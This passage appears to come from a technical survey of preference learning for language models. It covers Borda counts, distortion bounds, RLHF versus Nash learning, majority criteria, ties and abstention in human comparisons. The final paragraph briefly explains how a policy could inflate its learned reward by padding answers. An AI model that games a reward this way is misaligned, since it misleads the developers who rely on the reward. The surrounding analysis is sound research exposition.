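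Whitfill and Slocum's impossibility theorem relied on trade-offs between prompts, whereas this problem can arise with only two outputs for a single prompt. Collecting more labels doesn't solve either problem. *The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training* (2025) adds that the difficulty does not require annotators to disagree. Even if the noise in their answers follows the Bradley–Terry model, there is always some training objective for which the trained model falls short of the best achievable one by at least a multiplicative factor.

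### Percentiles instead of utilities

Another result by Siththaranjan and colleagues expresses the difference between the Borda count and average utility in a single formula. For each possible hidden context z, let F_z(u) be the share of options with utility below u, plus half the share with utility exactly u. This is the percentile of an option worth u in that context. Then

Borda count of a = average over z of F_z(utility of a in z).

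Average utility is the same expression without F_z, so comparisons average each utility's percentile instead of the utility itself. The change from 10 to 1,000 had no effect because B was already the better of the two options in those cases, and its percentile could not go any higher.

Percentiles convey some information about the size of the difference between two options when other options lie between them. If we add an option C that is always worth 5 to the example from Casper and colleagues, B comes first in 40% of cases and last in 60%, for a Borda count of 0.43. A comes last in 40% of cases and second in 60%, for a count of 0.37. C's count is 0.70. The Borda counts now rank the options C, B, A, which matches their averages of 5, 4 and 1, even though A still beats B in 60% of comparisons.

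This success is partly luck. If C were always worth 1.5, no label would change, and C would still score above B, even though B's average is 4. A large gap in value affects the scores only if other options happen to fall inside it.

If the options were spread evenly over the same range of utilities in every context, percentiles would rise in a straight line with utility, and the Borda count would give the same order as the average. With a bell-shaped spread, percentiles rise more slowly at both ends, so comparisons underweight very good and very bad options. Moving from the middle to one standard deviation above it raises an option from the 50th percentile to the 84th, but moving from two standard deviations above to three raises it only from the 97.7th to the 99.9th.

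Siththaranjan and colleagues checked the theory in a simulation with options numbered from 0 to 1. An option below 0.8 was worth its own number, while an option from 0.8 upwards was worth either twice its number or nothing, with equal probability. Each option's average utility therefore equals its number, so option 1 is the best. Under the percentile formula, however, the Borda count climbs to 0.9 just below option 0.8, drops to 0.45 at option 0.8, and recovers only to 0.55 at option 1.

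Scores fitted to simulated comparisons closely followed the Borda count and departed from average utility. A policy that picked the highest-scoring option would choose one just under 0.8, with an average utility about a fifth below the highest achievable.

Option 1 scores much lower than an option just below 0.8 because it loses half its comparisons with nearly worthless options, which the safer option always beats. The median does not explain this result either, since the two options tie head to head, each winning exactly half the time. In the same simulation, the paper's detection method, distributional preference learning, correctly showed that utilities vary widely in the upper range.

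### Resistance to extreme values

The average, which has been the standard so far, is sensitive to extreme values, and some extreme values are mistakes. If 99 labelers score an answer 5 and one types 1,000 by accident, the average is almost 15 while the median stays at 5. *Beyond Expected Return* (2023), a paper on evaluating reinforcement learning policies, gives this robustness to outliers as a reason to report the median.

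Comparisons, like the median, limit the effect of extreme values. A mistaken answer counts as one vote however wrong it is, so if 5% of the answers about a pair are wrong, the win rate moves by at most five percentage points. A labeler who wants to manipulate the result can't gain influence by claiming that an output is worth a million. If the evaluators who judged B to be worth 10 had been misled by its confident tone, the policy would be right to prefer A.

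Siththaranjan and colleagues accept that underweighting extreme utilities can be good or bad, and warn that catering to people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous. Halpern and colleagues say the Borda count favours broadly acceptable responses, and cite the classic criticism that this rewards blandness.

The robustness of comparisons helps when extreme values are errors, but comparisons discount real disasters in the same way. A developer who has scores but distrusts the extreme ones can cap them instead. In the example of rare losses, counting any loss above 20 as 20 gives the risky option an average of −0.05, so the developer would still reject it. With a cap of 10, the average rises to +0.45 and the developer would accept it. The cap is debatable, but it is visible and can be set to reflect the stakes.

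Another defence is that average utility is the wrong standard for this kind of data. In *Preference learning made easy*, Zhang and Ranganath (2025) ask which evaluations of a model the comparison data can support without further assumptions. They require that, for a fixed prompt and pair of outputs, the evaluation rise with the probability that people prefer the model's output. It must also weight prompts, outputs and rival outputs by how often they occur. They prove that only a form of win rate meets both requirements. This is an average of the preference probabilities, which may first be rescaled by an increasing function. Average reward qualifies only if the Bradley–Terry model is true.

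This is a sound argument about what the data can measure, but it doesn't show that a developer should be content with that. Someone who deploys the risky option will suffer the losses of 100 whether or not the data recorded them. Win rate is also measured against an opponent, and when Bradley–Terry fails, the policy with the highest win rate can depend on which opponent the developer chooses. In the three-option example, Q has the highest win rate against an even mix of all three options, but P has the highest win rate against Q.

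### Tests in trained policies

The evidence for the median claim is mostly mathematical. Siththaranjan and colleagues fitted scores in a simulation but did not train a policy, and few studies have tested the claim by training one.

*Models of human preference for learning reward functions* reports a related experiment in an appendix. The researchers built ten small grid worlds in which a simulated agent could end its run in one safe cell or in one of several risky cells. A risky cell gave a high or a low reward with equal probability. They then trained agents on preferences from two kinds of simulated labeler. One kind judged a run by the reward it collected, and the other by its regret, meaning how far it fell short of the best available behaviour.

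With noisy labels, learning from regret led to near-optimal behaviour in every world under all four sets of rewards. Learning from collected reward did so in every world under three of the sets, but in none under the fourth. This fits the argument, since a labeler who judges by collected reward reacts to how the gamble turned out. But the experiment was designed to compare two theories of how people judge, it did not vary the median and the average separately, and no people took part.

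The nearest evidence for language models is indirect. Whitfill and Slocum report that adding people's stated willingness to pay to the training data improved results on Arena-Hard, a chatbot benchmark. But they describe the benchmark as preference-based, so a better score on it doesn't show that average utility rose.

Programming tasks would allow a more direct test, because automatic checks can measure each solution's true value. A developer could compare reliable programs that earn partial credit with ambitious ones that either pass every check or fail completely, choosing the mix so that the ambitious programs have the higher average score but lose most comparisons. Training one policy on the comparisons and another on the scores would show how much using comparisons lowers average performance. The test would also have to measure how well each reward model predicts from the code which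 ambitious programs will fail, since the performance gap should shrink as those predictions improve.

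## Pooling comparisons from people who disagree

When many people label the data, the identity of the person who gave each answer is an important piece of hidden context. Developers usually fit one score to everybody's comparisons and serve everybody the same policy. Siththaranjan and colleagues illustrate the danger with an imagined chatbot that helps American high-school students apply to college. The company asks its customers whether they like answers that mention the Pell Grant, an aid programme for low-income students. Most customers are well off and prefer other content, so the chatbot learns to mention the grant less. The majority gains slightly, but poorer students lose advice they need on how to afford college.

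Suppose 20% of customers have low incomes. On a scale from 0 to 1, an answer that mentions the grant is worth 1 to them and 0 to everyone else. An answer without it is worth 0 to them and 0.02 to everyone else. Mentioning the grant is therefore worth 0.2 on average, and leaving it out is worth 0.016. But if nobody makes mistakes, the answer without the grant wins 80% of comparisons, so its score is higher by ln 4 (about 1.4). If the starting policy is equally likely to give either answer, the ideal policy mentions the grant 20% of the time at β = 1 and about once in a million answers at β = 0.1.

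Pooled comparisons can favor the response that people value less on average, even when individual choices include random errors. In an example from *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025), everyone values one response at 0.5. A second response is valued at 1 by 90% of people and at −10 by the remaining 10%, who find it offensive. Each person chooses according to a Bradley–Terry model based on their own values, so the majority picks the second response 62% of the time and the minority almost never does. The second response wins 56% of all comparisons, although its average value is −0.1, compared with 0.5 for the first.

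### Strategic answers

Fitted scores rank options by Borda count, and Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that this voting rule can reward people for misreporting their preferences. Take three of the answers about autumn leaves: A (short and correct), B (long and correct) and D (false). Suppose 55% of labelers rank them A, B, D and 45% rank them B, A, D. If everyone answers honestly, A beats B 55% of the time and D every time, for a total of 0.55 + 1 = 1.55. B's total is 0.45 + 1 = 1.45, so A scores highest.

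Now suppose the 45% claim to prefer the false answer to the short one. A's total falls to 0.55 + 0.55 = 1.10, so B, still at 1.45, comes first. The data also wrongly indicate that nearly half of labelers prefer a false answer to a correct one.

If the data contained only A and B, lying about a preference could only hurt the liar's side. With more options, lying can help, but only if the liars have some idea of what other people prefer and there are enough of them. Paid labelers have little reason to try this, but a company's supporters voting on a public leaderboard might.

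### Distortion

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measure how much average utility a method can lose when people disagree. They divide the best average utility that any permitted policy could achieve by the average utility of the policy the method produces. The method's distortion is the largest value of this ratio over all possible populations. A distortion of 1 means the method loses nothing, and a distortion of 2 means average utility can be as low as half of what was achievable.

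They assume that each person has a utility between 0 and 1 for every option and answers according to their own Bradley–Terry model. Everyone has the same sharpness c, which was introduced earlier as a measure of how consistently a person chooses. (The paper writes it as β, but it is unrelated to the penalty weight.) At c = 4.6, a person picks their least favourite option over their favourite 1% of the time.

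This assumption makes the Pell Grant example much less alarming. At c = 4.6, a high-income customer with a gap of 0.02 prefers the answer without the grant only 52% of the time, while a low-income customer picks the grant answer 99% of the time. The grant answer then wins 58% of comparisons, because the majority's nearly random choices cancel out. But real customers may reject an irrelevant paragraph as consistently as a spelling mistake, even when little is at stake.

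Even under this favourable assumption, no method can avoid some loss if each person answers only once. The proof uses a population like the following, again with c = 4.6. Option X competes with many others, which are all equally good.

| Group | Share of people | Value of X | Value of any other option | Chance of picking X |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minority | 18.7% | 1 | 0 | 99% |
| Majority | 81.3% | 0 | 0.1 | 38.7% |
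| Everyone | 100% | 0.187 average | 0.081 average | 50% |

Every option wins half its comparisons, including X, whose average is 2.3 times as high as any other option's. The developer sees results that look like coin tosses, so no method can find X except by luck.

The cause is the S-shaped curve, or sigmoid, that turns utility gaps into choice probabilities. If choice probabilities rose in a straight line with the gap, an option's win rate would directly reveal the difference in average utility. The sigmoid is steep near zero and flattens out. A gap of 0.1 moves a person's choice probability 11 points away from 50%, but a gap of 1, ten times as large, moves it only 49 points. Weak preferences therefore count for 2.3 times as much as strong ones, relative to their size. As the majority's gap shrinks towards zero, this ratio approaches

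(c / 2) × (1 + exp(−c)) / (1 − exp(−c)),

which is the lowest distortion any method can guarantee when there are many options. For large c it is about c/2.

| Sharpness c | Chance of picking the worst option over the best | Lowest distortion any method can guarantee | Upper bound for RLHF with no limit on moving from the starting model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27% | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 2 | 12% | 1.31 | 1.72 |
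| 4.6 | 1% | 2.34 | 5.5 |
| 10 | 0.005% | 5.0 | 25 |

The guarantee gets worse as people make fewer errors, because someone who almost never errs reveals little about how strongly they feel. These are worst cases, produced by a finely balanced population. If everyone shares a favourite option and the policy is free to choose it, both RLHF and the alternative described next will find it.

### RLHF and Nash learning

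With no penalty for moving away from the starting model, RLHF always picks the option with the highest Borda count. Gölz and colleagues prove that in this case RLHF's distortion is at most the square of the lowest possible distortion, and at least about c when c is large.

The results are much worse when the policy has to stay near a starting model. In an example adapted from their proof, with c = 10, all but 0.02% of people value option J at 0.1, K at 0 and L at 1. The other 0.02% value K at 1 and both J and L at 0. K beats L in 2.5 of every 10,000 comparisons, and J beats L in 2.2. If L appears in the comparisons more than about 21,000 times as often as J or K, the scores depend mainly on these rare wins, and K scores higher than J. If the starting model also almost never produces L, the policy can only shift between J and K, and RLHF picks K, whose average value is about 500 times lower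 than J's. Losses of this kind grow exponentially with c.

They also prove that the distortion has no upper limit if the two outputs in a pair aren't drawn independently. This could matter for leaderboards such as Arena, which fits the same kind of scores and shows new and highly ranked models more often than others.

Nash learning from human feedback avoids these failures by using estimates of how often people prefer one output to another, instead of fitting a score to each output. The developer then looks for a policy that no other permitted policy beats more than half the time. This is the Nash equilibrium of a game in which two players each choose a policy and try to win the comparison. Developers approximate it by training the policy against itself or a similar opponent.

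In the earlier example where RLHF favoured Q, option P beats Q and R in 60% of comparisons each. The Nash policy therefore always picks P, which averages 6, compared with 2.8 for Q. In the earlier example of a cycle among three options, the Nash policy produces each option a third of the time.

The Nash policy's distortion is exactly the lowest possible, whatever the starting model and however the developer samples the pairs. This is because the Nash policy wins at least half its comparisons with every permitted rival, including the one with the highest average utility. Since weak preferences can outweigh strong ones by a factor of at most 2.34 at c = 4.6, a policy that wins at least half the time must have at least 1/2.34, or 43%, of its rival's average utility.

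The Nash policy can give a poor result despite its optimal guarantee. With only two options, it picks whichever wins more often, so if customers answer without error, it never mentions the Pell Grant.

More recent work makes RLHF look better. *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, a 2026 paper by Oko, Ulichney and colleagues, traces the exponential loss to the mismatch between the outputs people compare and the outputs the starting model produces. In the example above, L dominated the comparisons but was almost absent from the starting model. The paper studies a version of RLHF that limits extreme scores before training the policy. When there is no mismatch, its distortion grows only in proportion to c, as the Nash policy's does, though with a larger constant. With a mismatch, some loss is unavoidable, but the paper describes it as moderate unless the mismatch is extreme.

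The InstructGPT team mostly compared outputs from the models they went on to train, so the mismatch was probably small. Developers who train on a public dataset of other models' outputs face a greater risk of a mismatch.

### Majority and Condorcet criteria

Average utility isn't the only standard for a collective choice. Social choice theory, the study of how groups combine preferences, offers several that use only orderings:

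- Majority consistency: an option that more than half of people rank first should come first.
- Condorcet consistency: an option that beats every other by majority vote, called the Condorcet winner, should come first.
- Pairwise majority consistency: if the majority's choices on all pairs form a consistent order, the result should be that order.

RLHF can fail all three. P is a Condorcet winner and 60% of people rank it first, but Q gets the higher score. In *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF*, Xiao, Shi and colleagues (2025) argue that RLHF still works well in practice because each pair usually has only one label. They show that with such data, the fitted scores put a Condorcet winner first.

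If the data contain every pair once, the fitted order ranks options by their number of wins, which is the number of rivals each option beats. This ranking method is called the Copeland rule, and it meets all three criteria.

This explanation has a weakness, because it applies to the winner in the recorded labels, which may not be the population's choice. Suppose a developer collects one label from a random person for each pair among P, Q and R. P beats each rival with probability 0.6, so it beats both with probability 0.6 × 0.6, or 36%. Q beats P with probability 0.4 and R with probability 0.9, so it also beats both 36% of the time. In the remaining cases, R wins or the three labels form a cycle. P, the population's Condorcet winner, is therefore no more likely to win than Q. In practice, a reward model also pools similar pairs, which again produces win rates between 0% and 100%.

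When several people label the same pair, Xiao and colleagues recommend replacing their answers with the majority's choice before fitting. With enough labels per pair, this puts P first. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) reports that Hollender and Kraiczy achieve pairwise majority consistency another way, by changing the weights in the Bradley–Terry loss.

Taking the majority's choice also discards information about the size of the majority. In the Pell Grant example, this turns an 80% win rate into 100%, so the best-fitting gap becomes infinite and the ideal policy never mentions the grant, even at β = 1. Xiao and colleagues recognise that choosing a winner is not enough for a model that can vary its answers, so they propose a further criterion, group preference matching, to make the policy's mix of answers fair to subgroups. They show that RLHF fails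 it.

Majority criteria can conflict with average utility. In the population with option X, if the majority group is slightly larger than 81.3%, X narrowly loses to every other option, although its average utility is still more than twice theirs. Gölz and colleagues use this to extend their lower bound to cases where each person answers many questions. The bound holds for any method whose policy, when one option loses to all the others, chooses that option no more often than uniform random choice would. The Borda count and Nash learning both meet this condition, so more answers from each person can't improve their guarantees.

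### Different policies for different groups

A single policy can't suit everyone if people want opposite things. Suppose half of users value one answer at 1 and another at 0, and the other half value them the other way round. Any fixed policy averages 0.5, but a chatbot whose answer depends on the user's group can average 1.

*Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) builds on this idea. The developer names groups in advance, such as age bands or levels of expertise, and people may belong to several. The method keeps one policy per group and serves each user a weighted mix of their groups' policies. After each comparison, it updates the policies and weights for all of that person's groups. With one comparison per person, the result approaches the lowest possible distortion in every group at once, measured against the best fixed policy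 for that group. If nearly everyone in a group shares a favourite answer that the policy is free to give, the group loses almost nothing.

The researchers tested the method on a public survey in which people rated four coffees. They treated the ratings of 3,369 respondents as utilities, generated one comparison per respondent for training, and measured the results on ratings they had held back. They also had the language model Claude Haiku 4.5 rate six answers to "Why is the sky blue?" while playing 16 personas. The table gives the average distortion in the worst-off group; lower is better.

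| Policy | Coffees | Answers about the sky |
|---|---|---|
| Group policies | 1.08 | 1.07 |
| Same method, one policy for all | 1.25 | 1.35 |
| Nash learning, one policy for all | 1.28 | 1.36 |
| Untrained, all options equally likely | 1.12 | 1.74 |

In the coffee study, both policies trained for the whole population served the worst-off group less well than random choice did. They raised the overall average but lowered it for several subgroups. But these tests were small and exploratory. The comparisons were calculated from ratings using a formula, and the researchers chose the coffee groups by judgement after seeing some of the data.

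The method would help with the Pell Grant only if the company had named low-income students as a group and knew which users belonged to it, both during training and afterwards. The error in a group's result depends on how many of its own members have answered, so covering small groups also requires more data overall. If a developer doesn't know who belongs to which group, it can aim for a shared policy that represents each group's favourite in proportion to the group's size. Brodkey and colleagues describe such a method, by Kim and others, that also limits what people can gain by misreporting their preferences.

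### Several answers from each person

With only one answer per person, we can't distinguish a population in which everyone is undecided from one that is firmly divided. We can tell them apart if each person compares option X with the same rival several times, answering independently each time.

After two answers, 61% of people have chosen the same option twice, compared with the 50% expected if everyone were indifferent. The developer now knows that people differ over X, but as many people chose X twice as chose the rival twice, so it isn't clear which side feels more strongly. After three answers, 23% have chosen X every time and 19% have chosen the rival every time, which suggests that the people who prefer X have firmer preferences.

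*How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?* (Aiyer and Shao, 2026) works out how many answers per person are enough to rank options by average utility. Let p be a person's probability of choosing A over B. With d answers per person and unlimited people, the developer can learn the averages of p, p², and so on up to pᵈ. The average utility gap depends on the average of ln(p / (1 − p)), which no finite list of these averages determines exactly, but the remaining error shrinks exponentially as d grows. The number of answers needed per person therefore grows only in proportion to log(1/gap), where "gap" is the smallest difference in average utility between options. The paper also proves that no method can improve on this by more than a constant factor.

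That constant can be large. Under their error bound, 12 answers per person are enough to keep one method's bias below an eighth of a gap of 0.1 when c = 1, but about 260 are needed when c = 4.6. Another method stops after a random number of answers, usually a small one, and gives extra weight to the rare long runs. In their simulations it averaged between 1 and 2.24 answers per person, though it occasionally needs many from one person.

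In practice, people remember what they chose, so repeating a question adds little information beyond their first answer. Many platforms also collect very few answers of any kind from each person. Aiyer and Shao note that an early Arena dataset had 240,000 votes from 90,000 users, an average of fewer than three each.

Asking each person about different options is more natural. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026), a survey of the field, describes work by Chidambaram and others as finding that pairwise comparisons alone can be insufficient to separate groups the developer can't observe. This is a reason to collect preferences among three responses (ternary preferences).

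| | Half the people rank | The other half rank | A beats B | B beats C | A beats C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First population | A, B, C | C, B, A | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Second population | B, A, C | C, A, B | 50% | 50% | 50% |

The two populations produce identical data if each person judges one pair, but not if each person ranks all three: B is everyone's second choice in the first population, and A is in the second. The ranking helps because it links several answers from one person. Asking each person about two pairs and recording who gave each answer would also distinguish the populations here, since everyone in the first population who prefers A to B also prefers B to C. Rank-breaking, which splits rankings into separate pairs, discards that link. It can protect against near-duplicates, as the earlier example with A′ showed, but it makes hidden groups harder to find.

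A developer who can infer the groups can train a policy for each, or look for a single policy that serves the worst-off group as well as possible. But three-way rankings don't guarantee that the groups can be found. Gölz and colleagues cite earlier results in which different mixtures of people produce the same data even when everyone ranks several options.

### Comparing strength of preference between people

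Average utility is a meaningful goal only if one person's gain can be weighed against another's loss, and comparisons don't provide a common scale for doing that. Only the product of c and the utility gap can be estimated from a choice frequency, so someone who picks the grant answer 99% of the time may care 4.6 times as much as someone who picks it 73% of the time, or may read more carefully. The distortion results avoid this problem by assuming that everyone has the same c and that all utilities lie between 0 and 1. Aiyer and Shao take no position on whether average utility is the right target.

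Economists have argued since the 1930s about whether one person's satisfaction can be compared with another's. Lionel Robbins held that no observation can show one to be greater than the other. John Harsanyi replied in 1955 that people make these comparisons constantly by imagining themselves in someone else's position. He also proved that if individuals and society both satisfy the expected-utility conditions, and society is indifferent whenever every individual is, then social welfare must be a weighted sum of individual utilities. But his theorem does not determine what the weights should be.

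Rescaling everyone's utilities so that their worst option is worth 0 and their best is worth 1 settles the Pell Grant case in favour of the majority, even though it looks neutral. With only two options, the gap between them becomes 1 for everybody, so the option with the higher average is the one most people prefer. The result also depends on which options are included. If one is an answer with the wrong application deadline, which would harm every student badly, high-income customers' mild preference shrinks back to a small part of their scale.

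Majority rule also depends on a judgement about weights, because counting each person's choice equally treats a missed chance of college as no worse than an irrelevant paragraph. Its defenders can say that equal counting gives nobody extra power for feeling, or claiming to feel, more strongly. But in the Pell Grant case the company can compare the harms without measuring anyone's feelings, by finding out how many students receive the grant and how many could not afford college without it.

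## Ties, two bad answers and missing reasons

The high-income customers in the Pell Grant example barely care whether an answer mentions the grant, but a forced choice between two answers makes them choose one anyway. It also gives people no way to say that both answers are bad or why they prefer one.

### The missing zero point

Suppose four answers to the question about autumn leaves have utilities of 10, 9, 2 and 1, where giving no answer has a utility of 0. Four answers to a question about a child's medicine have utilities 12 points lower, at −2, −3, −10 and −11, so all of them are worse than no answer. Yet the two prompts produce the same labels in all six pairs, the same ranking and the same winner in a best-of-4 query. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the choice frequencies also match, because they depend only on differences in utility.

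This does no harm if the system has to answer and the developer only wants the best answer available, because −2 is the right choice from a bad set. The constant for each prompt also cancels out of policy training. It does matter when the system could decline or pass the question to a person, when the developer wants to know which prompts the system handles badly, or when someone reuses the "chosen" answers as examples of good work.

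One solution is to include a response that declines to answer among the outputs that labelers compare. *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention* (2026) does this for legal questions, where declining beats trying to answer if the supplied documents don't contain enough information. In the example above, declining would beat all four answers about the medicine and lose to all four about leaves.

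Another is to let labelers reject everything. Rho and Lee (2025), in *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling*, treat "reject all" as one more option in a best-of-k query and fix its score at zero. An output's score is then

ln(probability of choosing the output / probability of rejecting all).

| Prompt | Choose first answer | Choose second | Reject both | Score of first | Score of second |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
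| Leaves | 72% | 24% | 4% | +2.9 | +1.8 |
| Medicine | 15% | 5% | 80% | −1.7 | −2.8 |

For both prompts, 75% of the people who choose an answer prefer the first one, and the scores differ by 1.1. Only the rejections show that the answers about medicine are unacceptable.

The zero point is still specific to each prompt. Rho and Lee expect labelers to be stricter about facts than about creative writing, so a score of 1 may not represent the same value for a poem as for tax advice. Their formula also relies on Luce's choice axiom, which near-duplicates violate. If 60% of people would accept an answer and the query contains two rewordings of it, each gets 30% of the choices, while rejection gets 40%. Both rewordings then score −0.29, which wrongly marks them as unacceptable to most people.

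Rho and Lee tested the method on a small language model that continued film reviews in a positive tone, using a sentiment classifier in place of the labelers. They counted false acceptances, which are unacceptable continuations that the reward model scored above zero. With best-of-N sampling, these rose from 104 at N = 1 to 210 at N = 32, even though average quality improved. Reward models sometimes score bad outputs too highly, and drawing more samples gives this error more chances to occur.

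The bar therefore has to rise with N. If 90% of outputs for hard prompts score below zero, a single draw passes a bar of zero 10% of the time, but the best of 16 passes 81% of the time. Raising the bar to the 99.3rd percentile brings the rate back to 10%. With bars set this way and up to two batches of 16 draws, false acceptances dropped to 63, while average quality fell from 0.486 to 0.466 on a scale from −1 to 1. It is much easier to judge whether a film review sounds positive than whether tax advice is safe to follow, so the method may do less well on harder tasks.

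### Acceptable-or-not labels

Developers can also ask directly whether an answer is good enough, but people's standards change. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, studied 1.26 million Arena votes from May 2023 to August 2024, when visitors could choose either answer, "tie" or "both are bad". They used only pairs of models whose versions stayed fixed. For the same pair, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.7 percentage points a month, from an overall average of 17%. It rose in all 14 pairs that visitors judged often in both years, from 15.5% to 23.3% overall.

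The relative judgements were much steadier, and the stronger model's share of the votes that named a winner showed no trend during 2024. Individual voters became harsher over time, and newcomers in 2024 were harsher from their first recorded vote than those who had arrived in 2023. Harder prompts could explain some of this, which can't be checked directly because the vote log contains no text. But when Chen and colleagues controlled for the recorded language, content, difficulty and length of the prompts, the trend towards harsher votes fell only from 1.71 to 1.57 points a month.

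An "acceptable" label from 2023 therefore doesn't mean quite the same thing as one from 2024. To correct for this, a developer can keep some unchanged models in the evaluation and measure how verdicts on them shift. Chen and colleagues estimated each month's shift from other models' pairs and subtracted it, which reduced the average trend for a model from 1.40 points a month to 0.19. The correction also removes any change in what users need, so Chen and colleagues advise reporting the current verdicts alongside the corrected ones.

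They also suggest asking for a forced choice and a separate judgement of acceptability. Arena's four buttons let people record only one of these, so someone who finds both answers bad, but A less so, can't express both opinions. A vote for A therefore doesn't show that A was acceptable. Asking separately adds one or two yes-or-no answers per pair and requires judging reference models repeatedly.

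Some developers collect such verdicts and then discard them. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) and *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describe two public datasets from Nvidia in which annotators could mark "Neither response is valid". In the later dataset, one such vote among three to five annotators was enough to remove the pair. This keeps some meaningless comparisons out of the reward model's training data, but it also deletes the evidence of which prompts the models failed on.

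### How often people choose a tie

People often choose a tie when they have the option. In nearly 1.8 million Arena votes, Chen and colleagues counted 18.7% for "tie" and 17.0% for "both are bad", so voters picked no winner more than a third of the time. Annotators in Bansal and colleagues' study called 31% of pairs equal.

The HelpSteer2 team left out an "equally good" button to stop annotators from avoiding a choice. Their data gives some support for this decision. The annotators had also rated each response's helpfulness on a five-point scale, and in 45.5% of the pairs with equal ratings they still consistently preferred one response. A tie button might have hidden those preferences. But 22% of the pairs still came out as ties when the team averaged the annotators' answers, and the team dropped them from training.

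### Tie models

Developers who do record ties need a model that predicts them. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties*, describe two extensions of Bradley–Terry. The first, by Rao and Kupper in 1967, assumes that people can't perceive differences below some threshold. It gives

P(A beats B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + ν × exp(r(B))),

where ν is at least 1 and a larger ν means more ties. Swapping A and B gives the probability that B wins, and a tie takes whatever probability is left. At ν = 3, two equally good outputs each win a quarter of the time and tie half the time.

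Davidson's 1970 model instead makes the probability of a tie proportional to the square root of the product of the two win probabilities. This keeps the odds of A winning rather than B at exp(r(A) − r(B)), as in Bradley–Terry.

The difference affects even developers who never fit a tie model. Suppose the true score gap is 2 and equally good outputs tie half the time. The table shows the gap that an ordinary Bradley–Terry fit would find.

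| Treatment of ties | Answers follow Rao–Kupper | Answers follow Davidson |
|---|---|---|
| Drop them | 2.8 | 2.0 |
| Count half a win for each side | 1.6 | 1.0 |

Dropping ties doesn't bias the estimated gap between two answers if people's choices follow Davidson's model, but it exaggerates the gap by 40% if they follow Rao and Kupper's. Counting each tie as half a win for each answer shrinks the gap under both models. *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties* (2024) proposes a correction for this kind of bias, but had no human-labelled ties to test it on.

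Chen, Yang and colleagues tested what tied pairs do to DPO. In one set of experiments, they sampled 32 translations of each sentence and scored them automatically. The best and worst formed a clear pair, and the two closest in score formed a tied pair. Adding the tied pairs to ordinary DPO, with the slightly higher-scoring translation as the winner, made the translations worse. Versions of DPO built on the two tie models used the same pairs without that loss. They also stayed closer to the starting model, as one would expect, because the ideal policy leaves the starting model's odds between two truly equal outputs unchanged. Ties from human labelers might behave differently, since people also declare ties for reasons other than closeness in quality.

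### What a tie means

Leaderboards commonly treat a tie as half a win for each model, which pulls their ratings together. Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Drawing Conclusions from Draws*, found that many ties are not good evidence that the models are equally strong. In three sets of Arena votes, 30% to 40% of the comparisons were ties. In a sample of 3,000, ties were 37% more likely on the questions GPT-4.1 rated easiest and 35% more likely on those it rated most objective. The likelihood of a tie barely depended on how close the two models' ratings were.

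When Tang and colleagues ignored draws while updating the ratings, their predictions of later results, including draws, became 0.5% to 3% more accurate in relative terms, depending on the rating system. The gain is small but makes sense. When two models both correctly name the capital of France, their equally good answers reveal little about which model is better.

A tie can also mean that the labeler can't compare the answers. Suppose a person whose father has just died asks what to do next, and one answer lists the practical steps while the other offers comfort. A slight improvement to one answer, such as fixing a typo, should make an indifferent labeler prefer it, but a labeler who can't compare the answers may still be unable to choose. Tie models treat both cases as nearly equal scores. Christiano and colleagues distinguished them by giving labelers a separate reply for each.

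### What a split vote means

If there are no such buttons, the undecided labelers end up among the votes for A and B. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, work out what a developer can still learn. In their model, a person may prefer A, prefer B or have no strict preference, and someone with no preference who has to choose tosses a fair coin. Three very different populations then produce the same even split:

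| Population | Forced votes for A | One person, asked twice, gives different answers | Says "no preference" if allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone's preference changes at random | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| Half always prefer A, half always prefer B | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| Nobody has a preference | 50% | 50% | 100% |

The developer should average out the noise in the first population, personalise the system for the second, and ask for more information or abstain for the third. But the developer can't tell which population they have from anonymous forced answers, however many they collect, because those answers give only the share of votes for A.

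The same is true of uneven votes. If A wins 70% of the time, every voter may have a firm preference, 70% for A and 30% for B. But as many as 60% of voters may instead have chosen at random, with half of them adding 30 points to the 40% who prefer A.

Asking the same people the same question twice distinguishes the second population from the other two. Saravanan and colleagues prove that stable disagreement equals twice the difference between how often two people disagree and how often one person contradicts themselves. Repeating questions would also show why the labelers discussed earlier agree 63% of the time. If the cause is independent mistakes, the same labelers will contradict themselves 37% of the time, and if it is stable tastes, they never will. An option to abstain distinguishes the first population from the third, which repeated questions can't do, but it doesn't distinguish the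 first from the second, so the developer needs both.

It is optimistic to assume that people with no preference choose as if by flipping a fair coin. Suppose 40% of people prefer answer B, and the other 60% have no preference but pick answer A because it is longer. A then wins 60% of the votes, although everyone who has a preference prefers B.

The abstention option also relies on an assumption that people use it only when they have no preference. Annotators may press it to save effort, as the HelpSteer2 team feared. It also combines ties, refusals and incomparability unless the developer offers a separate button for each.

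The method needs a lot of data for each comparison. Suppose the true levels of stable disagreement and abstention are each 0.1 from the cut-off at which the developer would act differently. Under the paper's bounds, guaranteeing the right decision 95% of the time takes about 960 answers with an abstention option, 15,300 repeated pairs of answers and 61,300 ordinary answers. Fewer may be enough, and the paper's simulations used only 512 ordinary answers and at most 64 of each of the other two kinds. Even that is far more than the single label per pair in most datasets. A developer could more realistically estimate disagreement and abstention for whole categories of prompts, at the risk of averaging over pairs that differ. The paper includes no tests with human labelers.

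### One label for several qualities

A single label covers accuracy, tone and length together, so a reward model has to infer which of them decided it. Suppose labelers care only about accuracy, but in every training pair the accurate answer is also one unit longer. A simple reward model that gives each quality a weight can learn only the sum of the two weights. If a sum of 2 fits the data, a weight of 2 for accuracy and 0 for length fits exactly as well as the reverse. A standard penalty on large weights would make each weight 1. A false answer two units longer than a true one would then score 1 higher, and the policy could raise its reward by padding its answers.

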